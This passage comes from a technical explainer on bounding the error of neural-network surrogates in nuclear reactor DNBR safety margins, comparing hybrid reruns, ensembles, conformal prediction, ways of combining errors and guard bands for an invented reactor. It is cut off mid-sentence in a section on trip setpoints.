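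It is hard to find an e that holds in *every* state, because tests cover only a sample of them. If the error exceeds e in a share δ of the states, each end of the range moves outward by δ. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (2024) examines a method that sets e to the worst error found in n test runs. A theorem limits δ to (C/n) ln(n/α) with confidence 1 − α, where C is a constant below 6. With C = 6 and 95% confidence, 1,000 test runs limit δ to 5.9%, which is more than four times the probability in question, and 10,000 runs limit it to 0.7%. In numerical experiments, the resulting upper bounds varied by almost a factor of ten, and a significant number were below the true probability. Ensembles and conformal prediction, two other ways of estimating a network's error, also rely on data, so they cannot supply an e that holds in every state.

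### Rerunning the code near the limit

Li and Xiu proposed a *hybrid method* that uses the surrogate for most samples and the reference code for the doubtful ones. For the reactor, it would work as follows:

1. Choose a threshold γ, the distance from the limit within which the network needs checking.
2. Draw the possible true states and run the network on all of them.
3. If the network's DNBR is more than γ from 1.30, accept the side that it falls on.
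4. If it is within γ of 1.30, run the reference code on that state and use the code's value.
5. Count the states below the limit.

A state can end up on the wrong side only if the network puts it more than γ from the limit and the code puts it on the other side, which requires a network error larger than γ. The share of states with such an error depends on the typical size of the error. Let E be the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. The share of states with an error above γ is then at most (E/γ)². To keep the error in the probability below ε, it is enough to choose

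γ > E / √ε

Li and Xiu prove this for a family of error averages, including the most common one, the root mean square. The surrogate can have any finite error, because a less accurate one only requires a larger γ and more reruns.

Many samples may need a rerun. If the network's root-mean-square error is 0.005 and the analyst wants the probability to within 0.1 percentage points, γ has to be 0.16, and 90% of the samples lie within that distance of the limit. The formula is based on the worst case for where the errors lie, and Li and Xiu note that the number of reruns needed may be much lower. If the error is known never to exceed 0.04, then γ = 0.04 is enough to keep every sample on the correct side of the limit. About 9% of the samples, or 900 out of 10,000, then need a rerun.

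A design study has time for 900 runs on a large computer, but a protection system must act before even one could finish. The 900 runs also cover only one reading. A thousand readings equally close to the limit would take 900,000 runs, nearly as many as the million states that Framatome's patent recommends for training the network. Readings far from the limit need no extra runs, because at a displayed DNBR of 1.60 practically no sample comes within 0.04 of 1.30.

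### When the reruns stop too early

The surrogate's error is rarely known, so Li and Xiu also offer an iterative version that needs no threshold. A program sorts the samples by their distance from the limit, reruns the code on the closest hundred, corrects the count and moves on to the next hundred. It stops when a batch leaves the estimate unchanged.

They tested this version on a simple decay equation with an uncertain rate and a failure probability of 0.35%, using a million samples. With a polynomial surrogate of degree 11, the program stopped after 300 reruns and matched the result of solving the equation for all million samples. With degree 5, it stopped after 1,000 reruns with an error of 0.25 percentage points, which is most of the 0.35% it was estimating. A batch that produces no correction doesn't guarantee that later batches won't produce one.

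Li, Feng and Wang (2023), in *Estimating Failure Probability with Neural Operator Hybrid Approach*, ran the same test with neural networks and found a worse case. Their ordinary network classified every sample as safe, and the first reruns found no failures either, so the program stopped with a failure probability of zero. When they forced it to continue, the estimate stayed at zero for about 2,500 reruns and settled only after about 175,000. A second type of network, which also receives information about the distribution of the inputs, gave 0.358% after 1,750 reruns.

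Li, Tang and colleagues (2019) had more success with ordinary networks in *A Hierarchical Neural Hybrid Method for Failure Probability Estimation*. In one test, a system fails if the sum of fifty random numbers is too large. The method estimated a failure probability of 2.25 in 10,000, against an exact value of 2.33 in 10,000. It used 2,000 runs of the exact model, half of them for training, while the reference calculation took 5 million. But a sum is about the easiest function a network can learn, so the result is little evidence of how the method would perform on a code that simulates boiling.

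### A second surrogate beside the limit

Fewer reruns are needed if the surrogate is more accurate where it matters. *Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement* (Li and Stinis, 2015) splits the input space into pieces and fits a simple polynomial to each, with more pieces in the difficult regions. *Integration of Local and Global Surrogates for Failure Probability Estimation* (Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reruns with a second surrogate.

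The method first fits a global polynomial surrogate to a few runs of the full model. It then marks a buffer zone of states where the surrogate's output is close to the limit. The zone's width is based on the largest error among the training runs nearest the limit. Inside the zone, the method runs the full model on a few more states, chosen where a polynomial fit needs data most, and fits a local polynomial to the results. The final estimate uses millions of samples, with the local surrogate evaluated inside the zone and the global one outside it.

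One test simulates the gas behind the shock wave of a spacecraft entering the atmosphere of Titan, Saturn's largest moon. Its four uncertain inputs are three reaction rates and the methane concentration, and "failure" means that an indicator of radiated heat is unusually high. Errors in the table are relative to the true probability.

| Test | True failure probability | Model runs (global + local) | Error, global surrogate only | Error with local surrogate |
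|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input | 14.6% | 5 + 6 | 6.8% | 1.6% |
| Two inputs | 2.54% | 40 + 17 | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Titan entry | 1% | 70 + 56 | 3.0% | 0.01% |
| Titan entry, higher limit | 0.1% | 70 + 56 | 49.5% | 0.2% |

The last two rows use the same simulation and number of runs. Moving the limit further into the tail raised the global surrogate's error from 3% to nearly 50%. None of its 70 training runs failed at the higher limit, and only one was in the buffer zone. The local surrogate's errors are for averages over ten repetitions. A single repetition would typically be off by 0.5% to 0.8%, which is still excellent for 126 runs.

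In the test with two inputs, 23,133 of the 10 million samples fell in the buffer zone, and Li and Xiu's method would have rerun the model on every sample in that zone. Gaymann and colleagues used 17 runs. When they limited Li and Xiu's method to 17 reruns as well, its estimates scattered about fourteen times more widely than their own.

This saving weakens Li and Xiu's guarantee, which relies on exact values inside the zone, because a local surrogate has errors of its own. The zone can also miss part of the boundary between safe and failing states. This caused the remaining 1.6% error in the test with one input, and the error disappeared when Gaymann and colleagues doubled the zone's width. The current version of their method assumes one connected boundary region and uniformly distributed inputs. A reactor core could have several separate regions, one for each place where DNBR may be lowest,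 and its sensor errors are usually closer to a normal distribution.

### More training data, slower progress at the limit

Training on more data reduces the average error, but the error in a small probability may fall much more slowly. Papadopoulos (2026), in *Law-Invariant Operators for Stochastic Mechanics*, measured both errors for an evenly loaded beam clamped at both ends, with 32 segments of random stiffness. A network predicts the beam's bent shape, and an exact formula gives the true shape. The safety quantity is the deflection at the middle, which exceeded the threshold in 1.095% of the 60,000 test beams.

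Increasing the training set from 500 to 9,000 cases cut the average error in the predicted shape by nearly three quarters, from 1.20% to 0.32%. The error in the exceedance probability fell by only about a third, from 0.32 to 0.20 percentage points. That remaining probability error is almost a fifth of the probability being estimated. The test beams followed a probability law that was absent from the training data, which may explain part of it.

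A larger network helped at a fixed 4,500 training cases. One with three layers of 128 units had a probability error of 0.20 points, against 0.49 for one with two layers of 64. Here the network with the lower shape error also had the better probability, but Papadopoulos's second experiment shows that this isn't reliable. It used a flat plate fixed along one edge, and compared two networks trained on different kinds of random stiffness:

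| Training data | Average error | Estimate where the true rate is 5.28% | Estimate where the true rate is 1.12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiffness varies smoothly across the plate | 0.38% | 5.75% | 1.30% |
| Stiffness independent in each element | 0.68% | 5.13% | 0.81% |

The second network had a larger average error than the first but gave a better probability estimate at the lower threshold. At the higher threshold its estimate was worse and erred in the unsafe direction, because the network missed more than a quarter of the exceedances. An engineer comparing only average errors could not have foreseen either result.

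The most direct remedy is to train on data from the failure region. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) estimates the probability that an earth slope with uneven soil will slide. A simple surrogate trained with extra samples from the failure region gave 0.067%, while the same type of surrogate without them gave 0.16%. The second surrogate erred on the cautious side by overestimating the risk, but it could have underestimated it. *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* (2026) shows the same weakness in a small demonstration. Networks trained on eight points had a low overall error but larger errors near the edges of the input range, where data were sparse.

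### How to test a network near its limit

If a developer tests the invented reactor's network on 1,000 states drawn at random from its possible true states, only about 90 will be within 0.04 of the limit, and about 13 will be below it. The other 900 or so mostly determine the average error, even though an error of up to 0.04 in any of them cannot change the exceedance probability.

Picking the test states by the network's output is more useful. The developer could draw 300 states at random from those with a network DNBR between 1.26 and 1.34, run the code on each, and count two kinds of disagreement. A *miss* is a state that the network puts above the limit and the code puts below it, and a *false alarm* is the reverse. Suppose there are nine misses and three false alarms. The excess of six misses is 2% of the tested states, and the band holds 9% of the probability, so the exceedance probability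 should rise by about 0.18 percentage points, to 1.5%. The uncertainty of that correction is about 0.1 points.

Counting misses and false alarms separately also shows whether the errors cancel. If the code's values scatter randomly around the network's with a standard deviation of 0.01, the exceedance probability rises only from 1.3% to 1.5%. If the code's values are consistently 0.01 lower than the network's, the probability rises to 2.3%. A test report should therefore give the signed average error near the limit, since the size of the error alone cannot distinguish these cases.

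Tests near the limit cannot find states where the network is badly wrong, such as one where it predicts 1.45 and the code calculates 1.25. Finding those states requires random tests outside the band. If n such tests find no misses, the share of missed states there is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This bound comes from the same calculation that gives 59 runs for a 95/95 limit. Showing that the share is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs with no misses.

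A developer who has already trained a network may have much of this evidence. The method in the Framatome patent, for example, leaves at least 20,000 simulated states for checking. If enough of them fall in a narrow band around the DNBR limit, the developer could sort the states by DNBR and report the signed error in that band without running the code again.

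## How is the network's own error added to the bound?

For the invented reactor, sensor error alone gives a 95% bound of 1.326 on the network's DNBR, but the limit of 1.30 applies to the reference code's DNBR. If the network is 0.03 too high for the states near the bound, the corrected bound is 1.296 and the reactor does not meet the limit. The analyst therefore has to subtract an allowance for the network's error. Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025) noted in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* that most nuclear studies that used machine-learning surrogates in an uncertainty analysis ignored the surrogate's own error, especially when the surrogate was a deep neural network.

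### Fifteen networks and one standard deviation

The practice of adding the network's error to the bound goes back to work in Milan by Secchi, Zio and Di Maio, published in 2008 as *Quantifying Uncertainties in the Estimation of Safety Parameters*. They wanted a 95/95 bound on the peak fuel temperature in an accident but could run the code only a few hundred times. They trained networks on those runs, used the networks in place of the code for the remaining calculations, and measured how reliable the networks' predictions were.

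For this they used the *bootstrap*. From a training set of 150 examples, a program draws 150 at random with replacement, so some examples appear several times and roughly a third do not appear at all. A network trained on this sample differs a little from one trained on another. With B such networks f₁ to f_B, the estimate for an input x is their average, and the spread is

σ_boot(x) = √( Σ (f_b(x) − average(x))² / (B − 1) )

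The expected squared error of a network has three parts: noise in the training data, the squared bias (the mistake that all the networks share), and the variance from one network to the next. A physics code always gives the same output for the same input, so the noise is zero. The bootstrap spread estimates the variance but not the bias, which Secchi and colleagues had to judge separately, using test cases.

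Their procedure, for a quantity that is dangerous when high, runs as follows:

1. Run the code on random inputs and train 15 bootstrapped networks on the results.
2. For each new input, average the 15 outputs and add one σ_boot.
3. Draw 2,326 random inputs, compute the raised outputs and take the 100th highest as the estimate of the 95% quantile.
4. Repeat step 3 for 150 batches, and report the median of the 150 estimates and a range around it.

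One test used a function with a known answer, 10(cos x₁ + sin x₂), where both angles are random. The networks, trained on 150 examples, fitted the function well, with an average absolute error of 0.66 on a scale from −20 to 20. The true 95% quantile is 16.95. The procedure gave 18.59, with a range from 17.81 to 19.56.

The bound of 18.59 is generous, since it is the 97.7% quantile of this function. Part of the excess comes from using the 100th highest of 2,326 values, which falls on average at the 95.7% quantile, so even a perfect network would have given about 17.4. The remaining 1.2 comes from the networks and the standard deviation added to their predictions.

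Secchi and colleagues repeated the procedure 50 times. In 98% of the repeats, the lower end of the range was above the true value. Without the added standard deviation, this figure fell to 68%, which they considered unacceptable for a safety margin. They describe the range as a 95% confidence interval for the median, but in their reactor case it runs from the 4th to the 147th of the 150 sorted estimates, which is the middle 95% of the estimates. Their success count is therefore fairly strict. The choice of one standard deviation is supported by this experiment, not by theory. If a network's error were normal with that spread and no bias, one standard deviation would cover it on the dangerous side 84% of the time.

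The real application was a blocked header in an RBMK-1500, the graphite-moderated reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. Each header feeds about 40 of the 1,661 fuel channels, and if one is blocked, the fuel's metal wall heats up sharply until the reactor shuts down. The safety limit for the wall is 700 °C. Secchi and colleagues had 480 simulations of the accident and used 440 for training and 40 for testing. Six of the twelve inputs were on/off modelling options in the code. The other six were pressure, flow, power and other plant conditions, with distributions based partly on the errors of the measuring devices, so the calculation included both sensor error and network error.

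The procedure gave a 95% bound of 688.4 °C, with a range from 685.6 to 691.4 °C. The 95% quantile of the 480 simulations was 684.9 °C, so the bound is conservative by 3.5 °C. The scenario passes with a margin of 11.6 °C.

The average absolute error on the 40 test cases was 8.22 °C, more than twice the 3.5 °C of caution, and the procedure adds no allowance for it. If the networks underestimated the temperature by that much at the top of the distribution, the bound would rise to 696.6 °C and the upper end of the range to 699.6 °C, still just under the limit. Secchi and colleagues cite the 98% from the test function to support their confidence in the reactor result, but this is weak evidence because the network error differs between functions.

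### Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks

Current methods produce a spread in several ways. Wu and colleagues describe the main ones:

- *Deep ensembles.* A developer trains several networks of the same design on the same data, each from different random starting weights. In the full version, every network also returns its own estimate of the scatter, and the ensemble averages the resulting distributions.
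- *Dropout sampling.* A program switches off a random selection of the network's units and runs it, then repeats this many times for the same input. The spread of the answers serves as the uncertainty.
- *Bayesian networks.* Each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. Training starts from a prior and approximates the posterior. To make a prediction, a program draws many sets of weights and runs the network with each.

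*Ensembles of physics-enhanced neural networks for the prediction of critical heat flux* (Pedroni, 2025) nests the 2008 bootstrap with random restarts, so that the spread reflects both the limited data and the randomness of training. *Optimized ensemble of neural networks for the prediction of critical heat flux* (Ahmed, Gatti and Zio) tests every combination of its trained networks and keeps the best-performing one, mainly to improve accuracy.

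All of these methods measure how much networks disagree with one another, which works as an error estimate only if networks that are wrong also disagree. Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, found a clear case where this condition fails, using laboratory data on dryout. Some of their networks predicted the critical heat flux directly. Others were hybrids, which start from an old formula such as Biasi's and learn only the correction. They trained each kind on 7,350 points and then on nine.

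| Model | Training points | Average error | Average reported spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 20, direct | 7,350 | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Ensemble of 20, direct | 9 | 35.4% | 23.5% |
| Ensemble of 20, Biasi hybrid | 7,350 | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Ensemble of 20, Biasi hybrid | 9 | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| Bayesian, Biasi hybrid | 7,350 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Bayesian, Biasi hybrid | 9 | 9.6% | 12.1% |

With nine points, the hybrid ensemble was far more accurate than the other ensemble, but it was overconfident. Its error more than tripled while its reported spread grew by less than half. This is probably because all 20 networks use the same formula, so they share its errors and make similar predictions. The 1.9% would have been far too low as an allowance. The Bayesian hybrid was less accurate, but its spread grew along with its error.

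The shortfall also occurs with larger data sets. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) tested a heat-conduction surrogate that was about 96% accurate and had 800 training samples. If the estimated spreads were right, intervals of two standard deviations would contain 95% of the true values, but those from dropout sampling contained 77% and those from an ensemble of five networks contained 52%.

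Computing time is less of an obstacle than it used to be. In *Native Fortran Implementation of TensorFlow-Trained Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a small Bayesian network inside Fortran, the language of many reactor codes, and a prediction averaged over 100 draws of the weights took 0.76 milliseconds. That is fast enough for one state, but 10,000 possible true states would take about 7.6 seconds, so a protection system would still need linearisation or a precomputed allowance.

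### Measuring the error on held-out cases

*Conformal prediction* measures the network's errors on cases left out of its training and uses them to set the allowance added to the bound. It does not depend on the network's internals, so it works on a single network of any design.

The *split* version, adapted to a DNBR network where only overestimates are dangerous, works like this:

1. Set aside n simulated states that played no part in training. These are the calibration states.
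2. For each one, compute the score s = N(x) − C(x). A positive score means that the network was too optimistic.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Compute k = 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, and take the k-th lowest score as the allowance a.
5. For a new state, state that the code's DNBR is at least N(x) − a.

The statement in step 5 holds with a probability of at least 95% for any network and any error distribution, provided the new state comes from the same source as the calibration states. Under that condition, if the new state's unknown score is ranked with the n calibration scores, it is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions. The chance that it lands no higher than position k is k/(n + 1), which is at least 95% by the choice of k. With 300 calibration states, k is 286, and 286/301 is just over 95%. With fewer than 19 states, k is larger than n and the method gives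 no finite allowance.

The argument requires only that the states are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probabilities. It doesn't require a normal distribution, a good network or a large sample.

But the 95% is also an average over all possible calibration sets. The true coverage varies from set to set, following a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With 300 states, its standard deviation is about 1.25 percentage points, so a developer could easily end up with 93% or 97%. This guarantee is weaker than the 95/95 statements that reactor engineers use. With 59 states, the 95/95 rule picks the highest score, while the conformal rule picks the third-highest, which has only a 57% chance of covering at least 95% of new cases. With 300 states, a developer who wants 95% confidence should take the 292nd score instead of the 286th, which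 usually makes the bound only slightly wider.

In 2025, Wu and colleagues knew of no use of conformal prediction in nuclear engineering. At least two nuclear studies used it in 2026, one on critical heat flux.

### How the methods did on critical heat flux data

In *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification*, Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on 22,872 measurements of critical heat flux in heated tubes, collected over about 70 years. They trained on 80% of the data, used 10% to choose between models and tested on the remaining 10%. The target for every method was intervals that contain 95% of the measurements.

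Plain conformal prediction used 300 calibration points and gave the same width everywhere, ±302 kW/m². The *adaptive* version uses a second network to estimate the local size of the error. It divides each error by this estimate, then multiplies the allowance by the estimate at prediction time. The other methods learn the interval during training. A *heteroscedastic* network returns a value and a standard deviation. A *quality-driven* network returns a value, a lower limit and an upper limit, and its training penalises wide intervals and coverage below 95%. The Bayesian version of the heteroscedastic network also has random weights. The table shows the basic variant of each method.

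| Method | Typical error of the prediction | Average half-width | Coverage on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conformal | 10.1% | 31.4% | 93.1% |
| Adaptive conformal | 10.1% | 22.8% | 96.9% |
| Heteroscedastic | 10.8% | 20.8% | 97.2% |
| Quality-driven | 10.1% | 19.2% below, 28.7% above | 96.0% |
| Bayesian heteroscedastic | 11.1% | 17.5% | 95.6% |

Cazzola and colleagues attribute the 93.1% coverage to the fixed width, but it may be chance, since it lies one and a half standard deviations below 95% in the Beta distribution for 300 points. The fixed width does explain why the average interval is so wide relative to the heat flux, because an allowance of 302 kW/m² is small next to a flux of 10,000 kW/m² but large next to one of 500 kW/m².

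The Bayesian network looks best, with coverage above target and intervals little more than half as wide as those of plain conformal prediction. But the comparison favours the networks that learn their own intervals, because Cazzola and colleagues kept only the versions that reached 95% coverage. Their coverage is therefore partly due to selection and is not guaranteed on the next data set. One variant of the quality-driven network also gave an upper limit below its own prediction in 2.6% of cases, which they flagged as unreliable. Adaptive conformal prediction gave intervals about five points wider, but its guarantee holds however bad the second network is.

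All the adaptive methods gave wider intervals where steam made up roughly 25% to 50% of the flow, measured by energy. This is the transition between DNB and dryout, and the half-widths from adaptive conformal prediction sometimes exceeded 100% of the prediction there. A fixed allowance does not show this increase in uncertainty.

The ranking may not hold for a DNBR surrogate. The networks here learned from experiments, and most of their error is scatter in the measurements. In the Bayesian network, this scatter had a standard deviation of 8.6%, compared with 2.2% for uncertainty about the network itself. A surrogate trained on a reference code has no such scatter, so all of its error is the kind that is hard to measure with ensembles. The networks in this comparison would also replace the heat flux formula, unlike a DNBR surrogate, and their error would enter the safety limit, as the scatter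 of the W-3 formula enters the 1.30 limit.

### Combining the two errors

Suppose that the developer of the invented reactor's network has used conformal prediction and found a one-sided 95% allowance of 0.04. In 95% of the calibration states, the network's DNBR is at most 0.04 above the code's. The allowance for sensor error is 1.645 × 0.045 = 0.074. The analyst wants a bound on the code's DNBR for the true state, which is

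C(x) = N(x) − [N(x) − C(x)]

Sensor error makes the first term uncertain, and surrogate error makes the second uncertain. How to combine the allowances depends on what the analyst knows about how the two terms vary together.

| Rule | Total allowance | Bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the sum of squares | 0.084 | 1.316 | Pass |
| One standard deviation off every output, as in 2008 | 0.098 | 1.302 | Pass |
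| Sum of the two 95% allowances | 0.114 | 1.286 | Fail |
| Sum of two 97.5% allowances | 0.136 | 1.264 | Fail |

The top row adds the allowances in quadrature: √(0.074² + 0.04²) = 0.084. This is correct if the two errors are independent and normal with mean zero. Engineers use the same rule for independent sensor errors.

The bottom row needs no assumption about how the errors are related. The final bound can fail only if the network's DNBR for the true state is below its own bound or the network overestimates DNBR by more than its allowance. The probability that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*), so the analyst allows each part a 2.5% chance of failing to keep the total at most 5%. For normal errors, the sensor allowance becomes 1.96 × 0.045 = 0.088 and the surrogate allowance 0.04 × 1.96/1.645 = 0.048, and the bound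 is 1.40 − 0.088 − 0.048 = 1.264. The best unequal split improves the bound by only 0.002. The developer can read the 97.5% surrogate allowance from the sorted scores without assuming a normal distribution.

Adding the two 95% allowances gives 1.286, which lies in between. By the union bound alone, it holds with at least 90% probability. But if the two errors are jointly normal, it holds with at least 95% probability whatever their correlation, because the standard deviation of a sum is never larger than the sum of the standard deviations.

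It is risky to assume that the surrogate error is independent of the sensor errors. The surrogate error is a fixed function of the reactor's state, and the sensor errors determine which states are possible. Suppose that the network has learned to respond too weakly to power, temperature and flow, as networks trained on noisy readings do. Whenever the true state is worse than the reading, the network's DNBR falls less than the code's, so the network overestimates DNBR. If its response is 35% too weak and it has no other fault, the surrogate error has the assumed size and the correct 95% bound is 1.286. The reactor should then fail, but the quadrature rule would pass it.

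If the errors are jointly normal, the reactor passes as long as the correlation between a low DNBR and overprediction by the network stays below about 0.49. A developer can estimate this correlation to within about 0.1 by running the code on a few hundred of the possible true states around one reading.

Quadrature also fails if the network's predictions are too high on average. If 0.02 of the 0.04 is a constant error and the rest is random scatter, the constant part has to be subtracted directly, and the bound drops from 1.316 to 1.303. If the whole 0.04 is constant, the bound is 1.286 again.

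The 2008 method, reversed for DNBR, subtracts one standard deviation of surrogate error (0.024) from every output before taking the quantile. The resulting bound of 1.302 holds with about 97% probability if the errors are independent and about 92% if they are perfectly correlated. The method is a reasonable compromise, but only if the bootstrap spread matches the actual spread of the surrogate's error.

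An analyst who already uses sampling can avoid the formulas. For each of the 10,000 possible states, the program draws a score at random from the calibration list and subtracts it from the predicted margin. The 500th lowest result is the bound. This method handles lopsided errors and a constant offset. It still assumes that the network's error is independent of the state, unless the program draws each score from calibration states that resemble the sampled one.

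### Coverage on average and coverage at one reading

Whichever rule the analyst uses, the main objection to the conformal allowance is that its guarantee is an average over states like those in the calibration set. The operator wants to know whether the bound holds for the states that could have produced the one reading they have.

Coverage over all states can differ a lot from coverage in one kind of state. Suppose the surrogate error has a standard deviation of 0.02 in 90% of the calibration states (the easy ones) and 0.07 in the other 10% (the hard ones), where the weakest point in the core is about to move. An allowance of 0.04 then covers about 95% of the states overall, including 98% of the easy states and 72% of the hard ones. The procedure is working as designed, and the developer's test report would show 95%. But if the plant is in a hard state, the bound fails more than a quarter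 of the time, and plants tend to enter unusual states in the accidents that the protection system is meant to handle.

*Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining* (2026) raises the same problem for surrogates that predict how neutrons react with reactor materials. Split conformal intervals can meet the coverage target on average while being far too wide in some cases and too narrow in others.

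Adaptive scores are the usual remedy. With a correct estimate of the local error in the example above, the allowance would be 0.033 for easy states and 0.115 for hard ones, and coverage would be 95% in both. But the local estimate has to be accurate even where data are scarce. Wu and colleagues tested this on a made-up function whose noise grew tenfold from the edges of the input range to the middle. Plain conformal intervals were too wide at the edges and too narrow in the middle. Adaptive intervals were only slightly better when a neural network estimated the local noise, but they followed the true noise well when a model built from decision trees estimated it. The average guarantee holds in both cases, so average coverage would not have shown which version followed the noise poorly.

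*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* (2026), which tests a surrogate for fusion experiments, presents its method's slightly narrower intervals in regions with little data as an advantage over a scaled conformal method. For a safety bound, narrower intervals are an advantage only if coverage in those regions is still at the target.

### Calibrating on simulated noisy readings

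One reply to these difficulties is to calibrate the whole chain at once. The developer takes each held-out state x, runs the code to get C(x), adds simulated sensor errors to get a reading r, computes the network's inputs from that reading, and scores the displayed value:

s = N(r) − C(x)

The k-th lowest score is then a single allowance for sensor and surrogate error together, so no rule for combining them is needed. The method takes no more runs of the code than calibrating the network alone. The developer should use one simulated reading per state, because repeated readings of the same state are not independent cases.

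Conformal methods can in principle handle noisy inputs. *Conformal Prediction for Astronomy Data with Measurement Error* (2024) builds intervals for a planet's mass from an inexact measurement of its radius. If the measurement errors belong to a broad family of symmetric distributions, the intervals reach their stated coverage even when the distribution of true radii is unknown and the assumed error distribution is wrong. The method handles only one input and takes too long to run on very large data sets.

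End-to-end calibration gets the combined error right on average over simulated states and sensor errors, but not necessarily for a single reading. The simulation draws each sensor error independently of the true state, so the sensor and surrogate errors are practically uncorrelated in the scores. With the error sizes assumed above, the invented reactor's allowance would be about 0.084, and it would be no larger if the network responded 35% too weakly. The states behind a display of 1.40 would then require 0.114, however, because for a fixed reading, a worse true state also means a more optimistic network error. The allowance is also the same whether or not DNBR is very sensitive to flow in a given state, so the sensor-error part of the bound, which sampling had tailored to the reading, becomes less precise. Dividing each score by the spread that linearisation predicts for that reading would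 restore most of this precision.

The average also does not reflect persistent biases, because the simulation draws a new flow-meter error for each state, whereas a real meter may be off by the same amount for a year.

The mix of states matters too, as *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (Choi, 2026) shows with air pollution sensors. Even if a cheap sensor responds to a given concentration and weather in exactly the same way in spring and autumn, the best prediction from a given reading can change because different concentrations are common in autumn. Choi corrects for this by using unlabelled readings from the new period to infer how the concentrations have shifted. The correction worked on artificial data, but on real data from one season to another and from one year to the next, coverage fell substantially below target. A stable instrument is therefore not enough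 to keep a calibrated interval valid, and a reactor that leaves the simulated mix of conditions would face the same problem even with perfect knowledge of its sensors.

The scores measure the network's error against the code, not against the fuel rod. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) proves that when the reference values contain errors, the intervals are not guaranteed in general to contain the true values, although they do in many realistic cases. Widening the threshold by an amount that depends on the size of the reference error fixes this. For the invented reactor, the limit of 1.30 already accounts for the code's error, as long as the network reproduces the code used to derive that limit.

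The most direct way to get coverage near a particular reading is to calibrate separately for each group of similar readings, but there is too little data to do this finely. Framatome's method leaves about 20,000 states for checking, enough for 66 groups of 300. Splitting each of the network's eleven inputs into a high half and a low half creates 2,048 groups with about ten states each, and a group needs at least 19 to give a 95% allowance. The developer has to choose a few groupings that matter, such as displayed DNBR and the location of the weakest point in the core, and accept coverage that holds only on average within each group.

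## How much caution is worth its cost?

When the invented reactor displays a DNBR of 1.40, the methods covered so far give bounds from 1.21 to 1.326. The limit is 1.30, so the reactor could keep running under some methods but would have to cut power under others. DNBR falls by 0.025 for each extra 1% of power, so each bound can be converted to a power level.

| Bound | Errors covered | Margin to 1.30 | Effect on power |
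|---|---|---|---|
| 1.326 | Sensor error, by sampling | +0.026 | Could rise 1.0% |
| 1.316 | Sensor and surrogate error, assumed independent | +0.016 | Could rise 0.6% |
| 1.286 | Both, as a sum of 95% allowances | −0.014 | Must fall 0.6% |
| 1.264 | Both, as a sum of 97.5% allowances | −0.036 | Must fall 1.4% |
| 1.21 | All sensor errors at their worst together | −0.09 | Must fall 3.6% |

The spread is 0.116 in DNBR, or about 4.6% of power. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, that is 46 megawatts. Over a year it adds up to 17 days of full output, worth about $20 million at an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour. A plant loses this money only while DNBR limits its power.

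### Wrongly running and wrongly stopping

OIML's guide JCGM 106 treats the choice as a trade between two errors. An inspector who accepts every item that measures within its limit will pass some bad ones. To pass fewer, the inspector moves the acceptance limit inside the real one by a distance w, the *guard band*. For DNBR, with limit L, the rule is:

accept if displayed DNBR ≥ L + w

The guide usually sets w as a multiple of U = 2u, where u is the standard error of the measurement. If the errors are normal and the prior is flat, a reading y comes from a safe state with probability Φ((y − L)/u), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. With w = U, a reading exactly at the acceptance limit, L + w, has a 2.3% chance of coming from an unsafe state.

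How often each error occurs also depends on how often the plant is near the limit. Let x be the true DNBR and r the displayed one:

P(unsafe and accepted) = ∫ over x < L, ∫ over r ≥ L + w, of p(x) p(r | x) dr dx

P(safe and rejected) = ∫ over x ≥ L, ∫ over r < L + w, of p(x) p(r | x) dr dx

Suppose the invented reactor's true DNBR varies around 1.45 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the only error in the displayed value is the sensor error of 0.045. Out of 10,000 independent readings, about 62 are taken when the true DNBR is below 1.30.

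| Guard band | Lowest accepted reading | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.300 | 22 | 190 |
| 0.045 (half of U) | 1.345 | 6 | 750 |
| 0.074 (the 95% bound) | 1.374 | 1.5 | 1,500 |
| 0.090 (U) | 1.390 | 0.7 | 2,100 |

Widening the guard band from zero to 0.045 causes about 35 needless rejections for each unsafe acceptance it prevents. Widening it from 0.045 to 0.074 causes about 185 for each one prevented, and the last increase causes about 630.

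The best width depends on what the errors cost. If wrongly running costs H, wrongly stopping costs C, and a reading has probability p of coming from an unsafe state, stopping is cheaper on average when pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C/(C + H). A 95% bound stops the reactor at p = 5%, which is the cheapest rule if H is 19 times C. A 99% bound is cheapest if H is 99 times C. OIML's guide leaves this choice to an economic analysis. In one of its examples, 10% of a machine's resistors are out of tolerance. A guard band of a quarter of U reduces that to about 1% of the resistors shipped, but the maker throws away 7 good ones in every 100.

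A factory measures each resistor once, but a reactor's protection system checks readings repeatedly, so rejecting 15% of them would shut the reactor down almost at once. Operators therefore have to hold power low enough that the displayed reading rarely gets near the threshold. As a result, a wide guard band mostly reduces output and only occasionally causes a shutdown.

### The allowance inside a trip setpoint

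A *trip setpoint* is the reading at which a protection system starts an emergency shutdown. U.S. rules require it to be set so that the shutdown stops an abnormal event before the plant crosses a safety limit. The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), Revision 4 of Regulatory Guide 1.105, describes a method the agency's staff accept for choosing the setpoint. The guide endorses a 2018 standard from the International Society of Automation, which the society lists as reaffirmed in 2025.

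The calculation starts from the *analytical limit*, the value at which the accident analysis assumes that protection begins to act. The engineers then:

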